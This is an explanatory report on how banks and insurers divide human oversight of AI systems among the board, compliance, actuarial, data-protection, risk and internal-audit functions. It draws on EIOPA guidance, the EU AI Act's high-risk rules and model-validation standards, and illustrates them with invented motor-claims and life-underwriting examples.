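# Dividing human oversight of AI among compliance, actuarial, data-protection and senior-management functions in financial firms

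## The functions that oversee AI in banks and insurers

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence when deciding whether to lend to a customer, what premium to charge and whether to pay a claim. The firm is responsible for those decisions whether a clerk, a formula or a machine-learning model produced them. Several groups within the firm share that responsibility, some by running the business and others by checking it. Most of these groups existed long before firms began using machine learning.

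Among lenders' uses of AI, credit scoring affects customers most directly. A model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The European Banking Authority's review of how banks use AI (EBA, 2025) lists credit scoring alongside fraud detection, identity checks, money-laundering detection and office tasks such as summarising documents. For insurers, the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, lists pricing, underwriting (deciding which risks to accept and on what terms), claims management and fraud detection. A model can influence a decision even when a person makes it. For example, a fraud score that sends one claim to an investigator and lets another through in minutes affects both customers, even if a person signs off each payment.

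The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among the 105 that completed the longer questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% give them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expect to let agents approve customer outcomes, start payments or execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year. The 9% figure covers only agents, so it would not include an older scoring model that declines loan applications automatically.

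Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses of AI in finance are back-office functions. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that EIOPA (2026) surveyed use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. About half have written a dedicated AI policy. In the UK survey, 94% of firms completing the longer questionnaire had firmwide policies or standards, yet DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and only around half reviewed their systems periodically. Writing a policy is much easier than checking whether anyone follows it, and the functions described below exist mostly to do that checking.

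### The three lines of defence

Financial firms commonly organise this checking under a scheme called the three lines of defence. Business units own and manage the risks they take, separate functions oversee and challenge those units, and internal audit checks both. The scheme's origins are obscure, but regulators began to adopt it seriously after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The best-known version is from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, which published it in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

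The first line is the business, whose people hold the risk because their choices create it. In an insurer, it includes the claims department that uses a model and the managers who decided to buy it. The IIA also places support functions such as administration in the first line. On that reading, the first line includes a technology team that keeps a claims model running and data scientists who build models for the business.

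Second-line staff, usually in compliance and risk management, use their expertise on risk to support, monitor and challenge the first line. They can tell a lending team that its model looks unsafe, and in many firms they can stop a launch. The lending team still has to manage the risk, even if the second line approved the model.

Internal audit is the third line. It gives the board an independent opinion on whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and it takes no part in running the business. The board oversees all three lines. It delegates work to management, receives reports from management and audit, and answers to people outside the firm.

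The 2020 revision dropped "of defence" from the name because, the IIA (2020) explained, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. Regulators and firms mostly kept using the old name. More substantively, the revision relaxed how strictly a firm must separate the lines. According to Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, each line in the 2013 version corresponded to a set of functions. In the 2020 version, the lines are roles that a firm may blend or separate, and one team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. All the roles operate at once, so the numbering does not imply a sequence.

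The IIA is also blunt about how much independence the second line can have. Because its advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. Only internal audit has that kind of independence. Regulated financial firms have less freedom to blend roles than the model allows in general, because the law often requires separate functions with their own route to the board. (Whether the whole arrangement catches errors is another matter, and the evidence on it is thin.)

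### What each function does and how independent it is

Insurers in the EU are governed by Solvency II, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009, since amended). Article 41 requires a clear allocation and "appropriate segregation" of responsibilities. EIOPA's guidelines on governance, published by the Austrian supervisor FMA, identify risk management, compliance, actuarial and internal audit as the four key functions. The detailed regulation under the directive requires each function to be free from influences that could compromise its objectivity. Only internal audit must meet the stricter requirement of full separation from management.

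The management body is the board or its equivalent. Insurance texts call it the administrative, management or supervisory body, a term that covers both countries with a single board and countries where a supervisory board oversees a management board. Article 40 of Solvency II makes it ultimately responsible for the insurer's compliance with the directive. EIOPA adds that board members are responsible for the overall use of AI in the firm, must know enough about its uses and risks, and must set the policy. The board cannot be independent of the business in the way that audit is, because it directs the business. Any detachment it has comes mainly from its non-executive members.

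Senior managers are the named executives who run parts of the firm, and some of them run control functions. The head of claims is not independent of claims handling and should not pretend to be, whereas a chief risk officer is supposed to be independent of the people taking the risks. Solvency II requires those who effectively run an insurer to be fit and proper. UK regulators can go further and hold a senior manager personally responsible for a breach in his or her area if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

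Under Article 44, the risk-management function helps the firm identify, measure, monitor and report its risks. It often also handles model validation, the testing of a model by people who did not build it. Where an insurer calculates its required capital with its own model, Article 44 makes the function responsible for both designing and testing that model. Such an insurer needs to separate the designers from the testers within the function, as well as separating the function from the rest of the firm.

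Under Article 46, which EIOPA's *Internal control* reproduces, the compliance function advises the board on compliance with Solvency II, assesses how changes in the law might affect the firm, and identifies compliance risk. For AI, EIOPA goes further and expects the compliance and audit functions to verify that the firm's use of it complies with all applicable laws and regulations. Compliance staff have the independence of the second line because they do not sell policies or settle claims. But they advise the people who do, and they may be slow to find fault with a process they helped to design.

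Only insurers have an actuarial function. It coordinates the calculation of technical provisions, the reserves an insurer holds against future claims, and checks the methods, assumptions and data behind them. Article 48, in EIOPA's online rulebook, also requires it to give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy and on reinsurance, and to contribute to risk management. The opinion does not carry a veto, and the people who give it must know enough actuarial and financial mathematics for the insurer's risks. EIOPA makes the function responsible for controls on AI systems that fall within these tasks. These would include a reserving model and could include a pricing model, because the function gives an opinion on underwriting. Actuaries often build pricing models too, so the insurer has to make sure that the people who build a model do not also give the opinion.

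The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart require many firms to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the use of personal data and monitors whether it is lawful. In EIOPA's scheme, the officer verifies that AI systems process personal data in line with those rules. The officer has unusually strong protections for someone outside audit. The firm may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the role, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interest, so the same person could not, for example, decide what personal data a pricing model will use and then judge whether that use is lawful.

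Internal audit evaluates the control system and the rest of the firm's governance. Article 47, which EIOPA's *Internal audit* reproduces, requires it to be objective and independent from the operational functions. It reports its findings to the board, which must decide what to do about each one and ensure that it is done. The detailed rules, also in EIOPA's rulebook, require internal audit to report in writing at least once a year and to check whether the firm carried out the board's decisions. Because auditors must be independent, the IIA says they should decline to give assurance on anything they are responsible for or recently were. For example, an auditor who helps design controls for a claims model in the spring cannot credibly audit those controls in the autumn.

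Banks differ from insurers mainly in having no actuarial function. EU banking rules and the guidelines under them name risk management, compliance and internal audit as the three control functions. A validation team within risk management usually checks the mathematics behind a credit model, which is the work closest to an actuary's. The head of risk at a large bank has some protection from executives, because he or she can't be removed without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. Data protection law applies to banks and insurers alike.

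### One refused claim

A hypothetical case shows what each oversight function should notice. A home insurer uses a model to read repair reports and sort water damage into sudden bursts, which the policy covers, and slow leaks, which it excludes. A customer's pipe splits overnight. Her plumber writes that the joint had corroded over the years and then gave way, and the model labels the claim a slow leak because the report mentions corrosion. A claims handler with a long queue accepts the label and sends a refusal.

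The handler had the best chance to catch this, since the plumber's report was in the file and contradicted the label. The customer's complaint gives the claims department a second chance. The claims manager is unlikely to read the report but should notice other signs, such as a rise in refusals for water damage in the month the firm started using the model, or handlers hardly ever disagreeing with it.

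Each second-line function would see different evidence of the same error. Compliance should spot a run of complaints about one exclusion and ask whether the firm is treating claimants fairly. Risk management should ask whether the validation sample contained any reports that mention both corrosion and a burst. The data protection officer should ask whether the handler really considered the case, because data protection law places extra conditions on significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

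Wrongly refused claims reduce what the insurer pays out, so the error can look like good news to the actuarial function. If the actuaries take the lower payments at face value, they may set reserves too low, and the insurer will be short of money when customers win their complaints. Someone in the function should ask why the cost of water damage claims suddenly fell.

Internal audit might pull this file in a sample, but settling the claim is not its job. It should check whether handlers had time to read the reports, whether complaints data reached compliance, and whether anyone acted on it. The board then hears about any pattern. If the model made this mistake only once, probably only the customer and the claims department would ever know.

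### Two meanings of human oversight

People use "human oversight" for two things in that story. One is a person looking at a single decision with the power to change it, as the handler could have done. The other is the work of the functions that govern the whole system by setting its limits, testing it, watching its results and, if necessary, switching it off. The following sections cover both and use "human review" for the first.

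Official texts do not always distinguish the two kinds of oversight. Under the heading "Human oversight" in its Opinion, EIOPA mostly describes the second kind, with roles for the board, compliance, audit, the data protection officer and the actuarial function. Elsewhere in the Opinion, it suggests increased human oversight where a model is too complex to explain fully, which could mean either kind. An insurer could therefore say it had followed the advice by hiring more claims handlers or by setting up a committee.

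The two kinds of oversight catch different errors. A reviewer reading one claim can see that the pipe burst, but cannot know that the model has mislabelled three hundred other claims. A risk manager can see from a dashboard that refusals have doubled, but until somebody opens the files, there is no way to tell which of them were wrong.

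## Listing AI systems and the duties that attach to them

The first task is to list every AI system the firm uses in a register, with its purpose, owner, supplier and possible harm. Compliance cannot check a system that nobody has listed, and audit cannot sample it. The estimate of harm matters most because it determines how much checking each system gets.

### Ranking systems by impact

Under EIOPA's Opinion, insurers should first assess how much each AI system could affect customers and the firm itself, then choose controls to match. The more harm a system could do, the more thorough the assessment should be.

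Several of the criteria concern customers. The insurer should consider how much data the system processes, how sensitive the data are, how many customers it affects, how many of them are vulnerable, and how far it acts without human involvement. A system that makes decisions about customers ranks above one that only helps staff with internal work. Any risk of discrimination raises the rank, as does use in a line of business that matters for financial inclusion (people's access to basic financial services) or that the law makes compulsory, such as motor insurance, without which people cannot lawfully drive.

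Other criteria concern risks to the insurer itself. They include whether it could keep operating if the system failed, what share of its claims, contracts or premiums passes through the system, and whether errors could change its solvency ratio, which measures whether it holds enough capital. They also include legal and reputational risks.

EIOPA gives no formula for combining these criteria. It is safer to rank a system by the criterion on which it scores highest, and to record the reason, than to use an average, which can hide a serious problem. For example, a model that reads the medical records of 300 applicants a year would score low on the number of customers and on solvency, yet it could wrongly deny a sick person life cover.

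The proportionality rule applies to every control in the Opinion. EIOPA expects very little for a system with minimal impact and much more as the impact rises. It also lets an insurer make up for a weakness in one control by strengthening another. For example, if there is no suitable alternative to a hard-to-explain model, the insurer can compensate with stricter control of the data or extra human oversight.

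An annex to the Opinion gives examples of records to keep for higher-risk uses, though none are compulsory. EIOPA took the examples from a 2021 report by its expert group on digital ethics. They include the reason for using AI, the staff involved, how they collected the data, why they chose one type of algorithm over others and the level of performance they consider satisfactory. For high-impact systems, the examples also include the training data and the model's settings, so that someone else could rebuild the model. The register can stay short and point to these records, and the insurer should revisit its approach when the number, type or importance of its systems changes.

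The Opinion does not apply to banks, but a bank could use most of the same criteria.

### How the EU AI Act sorts financial systems

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few practices and attaches heavy duties to high-risk systems. Most other systems carry only light duties, such as telling customers when they are talking to a machine. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Two of them are core business for banks and insurers: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

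The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed official interpretation of that list. They are a consultation draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but firms have little other guidance. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the European actuarial association's response, Hadjistyllis (2026) writes that the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act.

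| Use of the system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Annex III names it |
| Setting an interest rate from another system's score | No | Credit pricing alone is not on the list, but one system that both scores and prices is high-risk |
| Scoring a company for a loan | No | The entry covers only natural persons |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications | No | The credit entry has an exception for financial fraud |
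| Calculating only a bank's capital requirements | No | It becomes high-risk if the same system also scores applicants |
| Underwriting or pricing life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III names it |
| Handling health insurance claims | No | Checking a claim is distinct from assessing risk or setting a price |
| Pricing, underwriting or claims in motor and home insurance | No | The entry covers only life and health |

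The Commission interprets "life and health" insurance broadly, including accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and policies that pay off a borrower's loan at death, but not insurance-based investment products. The fraud exception for credit systems does not apply to insurance, so a life-pricing system with a fraud feature is high-risk as a whole unless the feature is really a separate system.

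Adding a person to the process does not change a system's class, because the European Commission looks only at the purpose intended by the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed. A listed system can fall outside the class if it performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment, but never if it profiles people. A firm cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats linked systems that together influence a decision about a person as one system.

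The Act's high-risk list includes a model that adds ten euros to a customer's premium but not one that helps the insurer refuse to pay for an operation, which can look odd to the customer. The firm has to correct for this in its own impact ranking, and a system with few duties under the Act may belong near the top of the register.

EIOPA's Opinion covers only the AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA limited the scope this way to avoid overlapping rules. The insurance laws behind the Opinion still apply to every system, so an insurer needs working control functions for a life-underwriting model as much as for a motor model.

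### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and life and health insurance.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A firm that builds its system to an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements, so without these standards it is unsure how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

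The high-risk duties also do not apply to a private firm's system that was already in service, or on the market, before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. For a purchased system, the relevant date is when the vendor first put that type and model on the EU market. An insurer that installs a vendor's model in 2028 could therefore avoid the duties if the vendor sold the same model to another insurer in 2026.

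EIOPA's Opinion does not cover an older life-underwriting model, because the model is still high-risk by class, yet the Act's high-risk duties may never apply to it. General insurance law and data protection law still apply, but neither was written with machine learning in mind. A sensible insurer would hold such a model to the Opinion's standards anyway. The register should also record when each system entered service and every change to its design since, because the firm may later have to argue that a change was not significant.

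### Two example systems

The rest of the discussion follows two systems at an imaginary EU insurer. The figures are invented, though the classifications follow the real rules.

| | Motor-claims triage model | Life-underwriting model |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Reads the claim form, photographs and repair estimate, and chooses a route for each vehicle-damage claim | Reads the application and medical reports, predicts the risk of death and recommends terms |
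| Yearly volume | 120,000 claims, costing about €300 million | 20,000 applications |
| Outputs | 72,000 to fast payment, 38,400 to a claims handler, 9,600 to an investigator | 14,000 standard terms, 4,400 higher premiums, 1,600 refusals |
| Role of staff | Nobody opens a fast-payment claim; only a person can refuse a claim | An underwriter confirms every higher premium and refusal |
| Builder | The insurer's own data scientists | An outside vendor |
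| Start date | In service since 2025 | First on the EU market in January 2028; the insurer plans to start in March 2028 |
| Class under the AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Covered by EIOPA's Opinion | Yes | No |
| Insurer's own impact rank | High | High |

The motor model is outside the high-risk list, both because it concerns motor insurance and because it handles claims. The insurer still gives it a high impact rank because it affects six times as many cases as the life model, in a line that customers must buy by law, and releases 72,000 payments a year without human review. A small bias would either cost millions in overpayments or send honest drivers to an investigator.

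The insurer may also want to check whether the model sends some ethnic groups to investigators more often than others. The Omnibus allows but does not require the insurer to process sensitive data for this check, and only if doing so is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough and tight safeguards are in place.

The life model is high-risk because it assesses individuals for life insurance. It predicts risk from each applicant's health and habits, which is profiling, so the exemption for minor tasks does not apply. The model remains high-risk even if an underwriter confirms refusals. If one component extracts diagnoses from medical reports and a second turns them into a risk score, the insurer should not register the first as a harmless document reader, because its output shapes the decision. The model is also too new to qualify for the concession on older systems.

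### Systems the firm did not build

For the life model, the insurer is the deployer, which the Act defines as a firm that uses an AI system under its own authority. The vendor is the provider and must design the system to meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. Under Article 26, the insurer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep the logs under the insurer's control. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and report serious incidents.

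Article 27 also requires firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them and what the firm will do if that harm occurs. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method that firms could follow, although the Commission wrote it for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average across rights, so a high risk of discrimination stays visible even if the risk to privacy is low.

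According to the European Commission, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the insurer retrained the vendor's life-insurance model on its own policyholders, it might take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

EIOPA also makes clear that insurers remain responsible for the AI systems they use outside the high-risk list, whoever built them. The customer's contract is with the insurer, and the supervisor licenses the insurer. If buying a model transferred responsibility, an insurer could avoid responsibility for its worst decisions by outsourcing them.

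EIOPA expects the insurer to obtain adequate information about a system's capabilities, its limits and the data behind it. If the vendor refuses to share this information because of intellectual property, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, an external audit, or its own testing and monitoring. Testing is probably the most useful of these, because the insurer can run old cases through the model without knowing how it works inside, and learn much more than it would from a vendor's assurance that the model is fair.

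### What registers leave out

Vendors add AI to software the firm already has. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's claims-handling software releases an update that estimates repair costs from photographs. Nobody filled in a form because the insurer didn't buy a new system, but its motor model now uses repair estimates from another model. The insurer could require vendors to give notice of new AI features, and it could have someone read the release notes. It should also ask claims handlers what has changed on their screens, since they may well notice first.

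Staff use of chatbots is harder to detect. An underwriter might paste a doctor's letter into a general-purpose chatbot and ask how much to add to the premium. This sends health data outside the firm and uses the chatbot to assess risk for life insurance, which is a high-risk purpose. Under the Commission's draft, a chatbot can itself count as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. If the maker has properly excluded such uses, the insurer risks becoming the provider by giving the chatbot a new purpose. The draft does not settle whether one employee's habitual use is enough to make the insurer the provider, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who bears which duties.

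The register should therefore list uses as well as products. "Chatbot, for drafting letters" and "chatbot, for summarising medical reports" are separate entries with different ranks. Firms can use training to teach staff which uses are not allowed. The Act requires firms to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the Omnibus they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

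Some models go unlisted because the firm decides that they are not AI. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, so much automated decision software falls outside it. Commission guidelines on the definition, which EIOPA quotes, also exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", with linear and logistic regression as examples. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will default, and insurers price with closely related methods, so a firm might conclude that its main scoring or pricing model is exempt. The awkward wording makes that conclusion risky, since a regression that sets a person's premium does more than speed up a calculation.

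EIOPA notes that insurance law requires insurers to govern mathematical models adequately, whether or not the models count as AI. The register should therefore include every model that affects customers or the firm's finances, with a separate column for whether the AI Act's definition of AI covers it. If the Commission or a court later interprets the definition differently, the firm only has to correct that column.

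## Dividing the work among compliance, actuarial, data-protection, risk and audit functions

Once the register shows which systems matter most, the firm has to decide who checks them. For EU insurers, the closest thing to an official answer is a four-point list in paragraph 3.30 of EIOPA's Opinion, which makes the board responsible for AI overall and divides the checking among compliance, audit, the data protection officer and the actuarial function.

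According to the paragraphs around the list, the insurer should write these roles into its policies, with escalation procedures, and train each group of staff for its role. The insurer can also choose to appoint an AI officer who advises every function, set up an AI or data committee, or discuss AI with employee representatives. It may outsource an oversight function as long as it remains responsible and the firms involved are independent of each other. For example, the vendor of the life-underwriting model should not also supply the people who check it.

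### Gaps in EIOPA's list

The most obvious omission from the list of a board and four checkers is the business unit that runs the system. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, handles this better. It covers banks and insurers, and gives every model an owner, who coordinates its development, launch and monitoring and maintains its documentation. It also defines a developer who builds the model, a reviewer who tests it, an approver who allows its use and a user who relies on its output. The owner of the motor-claims model should be the head of motor claims, because that department benefits from faster payments and hears from customers when the model gets a claim wrong.

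The list also leaves out the risk-management function. The omission is probably accidental, since EIOPA elsewhere lets insurers build on their existing model risk frameworks, and Solvency II already makes this function responsible for monitoring risk. But an insurer that relied on the four bullet points would have nobody to test its models. Few compliance staff could tell whether a repair-cost estimate is accurate, even though they can say whether the law permits it.

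Compliance and audit share a single task on the list, verifying that the use of AI complies with all applicable laws. Compliance can check each important system before launch and after any major change, and audit can later test whether compliance did so properly. This works better than having both functions do the same check, which duplicates work, or dividing the systems between them, which makes audit part of a control it is supposed to assess. According to ECIIA's *EIOPA Launches Consultation on AI Governance and Risk Management in Insurance*, Europe's internal auditors also wanted EIOPA to clarify the difference between internal and external audit. The final list still refers only to the audit function, so the insurer's policy should specify internal or external audit.

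Claims systems leave a bigger gap in actuarial oversight. The motor-claims model neither calculates reserves nor underwrites, so it probably falls outside the actuarial function's remit, but it can still badly distort the reserves. Suppose that before introducing the model, the insurer had usually paid 60% of a year's claims by year-end. A simple reserving method divides the amount paid so far by 0.6 to estimate the final cost. The model then speeds up payments, so by year-end the insurer has paid 75% of the year's €300 million, or €225 million. An actuary who doesn't know about the change divides €225 million by 0.6 and expects a final cost of €375 million. The insurer therefore sets aside €150 million for unpaid claims when it needs only €75 million.

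The claims department therefore has to consult the actuaries before launch, even though the actuarial function doesn't control the model. In its response to EIOPA's draft Opinion, summarised in *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe named claims automation and non-life pricing as uses that could affect customers significantly despite falling outside the high-risk class. It wanted EIOPA to clarify when such uses need stronger governance.

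Fairness causes a different problem because several functions share responsibility for it and may disagree. Compliance deals with discrimination as a legal matter, the data protection officer is concerned with the sensitive data needed to detect it, and actuaries consider pricing fair when people with the same risk pay the same price. EIOPA warns that some statistical measures of fairness between groups can contradict this actuarial definition.

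The measures can also give conflicting results. The motor model sends 8% of claims to an investigator. Suppose that 2% of claims from one group of drivers are fraudulent and 4% from another, and that in both groups the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 6% of the honest ones. The model passes a test called equalised odds, because honest claims have the same chance of being investigated in either group, and so do fraudulent ones. But it flags about 7.5% of all claims from the first group and 9% from the second, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates overall. A compliance officer using one test and a data scientist using the other could disagree about whether the model is fair. The insurer should name one person to choose the measure, preferably before anyone has seen the results. The head of compliance is the natural choice, and should consult the actuaries and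 data scientists before deciding.

### When the checker helped to build the system

Because actuaries often build pricing models, the actuarial function can find itself giving an opinion on its colleagues' work. The risk is greatest at insurers where the chief actuary runs both pricing and the actuarial function. For example, the pricing actuaries might adjust the life-underwriting model so that it recommends higher premiums for applicants with diabetes. If the chief actuary then gives the actuarial function's opinion on underwriting policy, he or she is assessing the work of his or her own department.

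Under EIOPA's general guidelines on governance, insurers should address such conflicts whenever they give the actuarial function extra tasks. The cleanest solution is for different people to run pricing and the actuarial function. If the insurer is too small for that, someone from risk management or an outside firm can review the parts the function helped build, and the opinion should name the reviewer.

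Actuaries naturally want a large role in AI oversight. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which gives the views of a working group and not an agreed position of the association, welcomes the opinion's explicit mention of the actuarial function and notes that actuaries must meet professional standards backed by disciplinary oversight. An actuary who signs a careless opinion can face a disciplinary panel, while most data scientists have no equivalent. This is a real advantage, but professional standards do not make people good at spotting their own mistakes.

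Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars data protection officers from having conflicting duties. In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21, 2023), a German chipmaker had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council. The EU Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must decide this case by case, considering the firm's structure and policies.

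On that test, the officer probably should not even vote on a committee that approves the life model, because the vote helps determine how the insurer processes applicants' data. Combining the role with another control function can also be a mistake. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. A small bank or insurer might easily give one person all four roles.

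Under the GDPR, the firm must ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that its processing is lawful. An insurer should therefore not make the data protection officer sign off each system, although EIOPA's use of "verifies" for the officer's task could suggest otherwise. The officer should give written advice before launch. An executive who rejects the advice should record why, and the officer can then take the matter to the board. An AI officer may ask the data protection officer for an opinion but cannot dictate its conclusion.

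### Model validation

Validation is the second line's main technical task. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued in April 2026, divides validation into three components.

The first is conceptual soundness. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and check whether the developers' tests support their choices. If the model's inner workings are too complex to examine directly, they can compare its results with those of other models or use techniques that estimate which inputs affected an output. For the motor model, they might ask why a photograph of the damage should help to predict fraud, and whether the model has simply learned to recognise cheap cars.

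The second component, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose the validators draw a random sample of 600 claims that the motor model sent to fast payment, and experienced assessors find that the insurer overpaid on 18 of them. That is 3%, which suggests about 2,160 overpaid claims among the 72,000 fast payments in a year. With this sample size, the true number could plausibly be from about 1,400 to 3,400. If that range is too wide to decide whether the model is acceptable, the validators need a bigger sample.

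Outcomes analysis is much harder for the life model, because its predictions take decades to check. If healthy applicants die at a rate of about 1 in 1,000 a year, and all 14,000 applicants offered standard terms buy a policy, the insurer will see around 14 deaths in the first year, which is far too few to judge the model. The insurer also never learns how long the 1,600 people it refused live, so a model that wrongly refuses people could still look accurate. Validators have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as published mortality tables and a comparison with experienced underwriters who assess the same applications without seeing the model's recommendations.

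The third component is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected after products, customers or data change. A repair-cost model trained on petrol cars, for example, may become less accurate as more customers buy electric ones.

Validation usually happens before first use. Under the US guidance, a bank may use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, but it should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal audit's job is to judge whether the firm's validation and other model controls are rigorous, and the guidance says it would generally not repeat the validators' work. The same division works for compliance and audit.

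### How independent validators need to be

SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was the standard text on validation for fifteen years. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", and it said that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the letter on 17 April 2026, so the many firms that still cite SR 11-7 in their policies need to update them.

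| Guidance | Applies to | Status | Position on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SR 11-7 (2011) | Banks | Replaced in April 2026 | Validators generally neither build nor use the model |
| US SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Current, but not enforceable | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| UK SS1/23 (2023) | Banks that the regulator allows to calculate capital with their own models | In force since May 2024 | Validation must be independent |
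| Canada E-23 (2025) | All federally regulated banks and insurers | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Review must be independent of development, but outside reviewers may do it |

The new US guidance is much weaker. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model controls lead to unsafe practices or break the law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, so US lenders now have less official guidance on the models that affect their customers most. The new guidance does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, but the agencies said they planned to ask banks for information about their use of both.

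The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes a shift in the approach to independence, from strict organisational separation towards the quality of the review. This has some merit, because a validator in a separate department who has never worked with claims may miss an error that a colleague of the developers would see at once. But that colleague may also sit next to the developers and share their bonus target. The Federal Reserve still expects people who challenge a model to have enough independence to stay objective, the expertise to criticise the model and the standing to get it changed. A firm that can hire or borrow people with the right expertise has little reason to give up the separation.

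None of this binds the imaginary EU insurer. Solvency II requires validation of the models an insurer uses to calculate its required capital, but no comparable text sets out how to validate a claims-triage model. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* is probably the most useful text to borrow from, because it applies to insurers and covers AI. The 2017 version applied only to deposit-takers, according to the letter accompanying the guideline.

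E-23 also avoids arguments about what counts as AI because, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, it covers traditional actuarial models as well as machine learning. The Actuarial Association of Europe, however, argues that generalised linear models, the transparent statistical models that actuaries have long used for pricing, should not carry the same governance burden as opaque AI systems. A model with twenty visible coefficients does take less work to check than a neural network, but the amount of work can vary without changing who does it. Someone outside the pricing team should review the coefficients of even a simple pricing model.

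### Separate functions, a committee or an AI officer

A firm could leave the work with its existing functions, bring them together in a committee, or appoint one person to oversee AI. The choice affects how quickly the firm can approve a system and whether anyone notices a problem that falls between two functions' responsibilities.

EU firms leave the work with separate functions by default, because these functions already exist and the law protects their independence. The AI Act also relies on them, since a bank or insurer that follows its sector's rules on internal governance automatically satisfies the Act's duty to monitor how a high-risk system operates. The Actuarial Association of Europe favours this design, arguing that insurers should build AI governance into risk management, actuarial work and compliance instead of treating it as an isolated function. The drawback is that each function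 can do its own job properly and still miss something. In the reserving example, nobody made a mistake within their own remit, but the actuaries applied their usual method because nobody had told them that the claims department was paying claims faster.

US state insurance regulators tend to favour committees. Their national association adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and more than twenty states have since issued it. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to have a written AI programme, for which senior managers who answer to the board are responsible. The bulletin suggests committees drawn from departments such as underwriting, claims, actuarial, data science, compliance and legal, but leaves insurers free to organise themselves differently. Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 goes further by requiring a cross-functional governance group at insurers that use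 external consumer data or algorithms built on it. The state applied the regulation to life insurers in 2023 and extended it to private motor and health insurers in 2025.

A committee would probably have caught the reserving problem, because an actuary would have been in the room when the claims department presented its model. But committees are less good at making anyone feel responsible. If twelve people approve a model that turns out to discriminate, each can say that the other eleven had no objection, so a named executive should make the final decision and sign it. A data protection officer or auditor who votes to approve a system also can't credibly assess it afterwards, so they should attend and speak but not vote.

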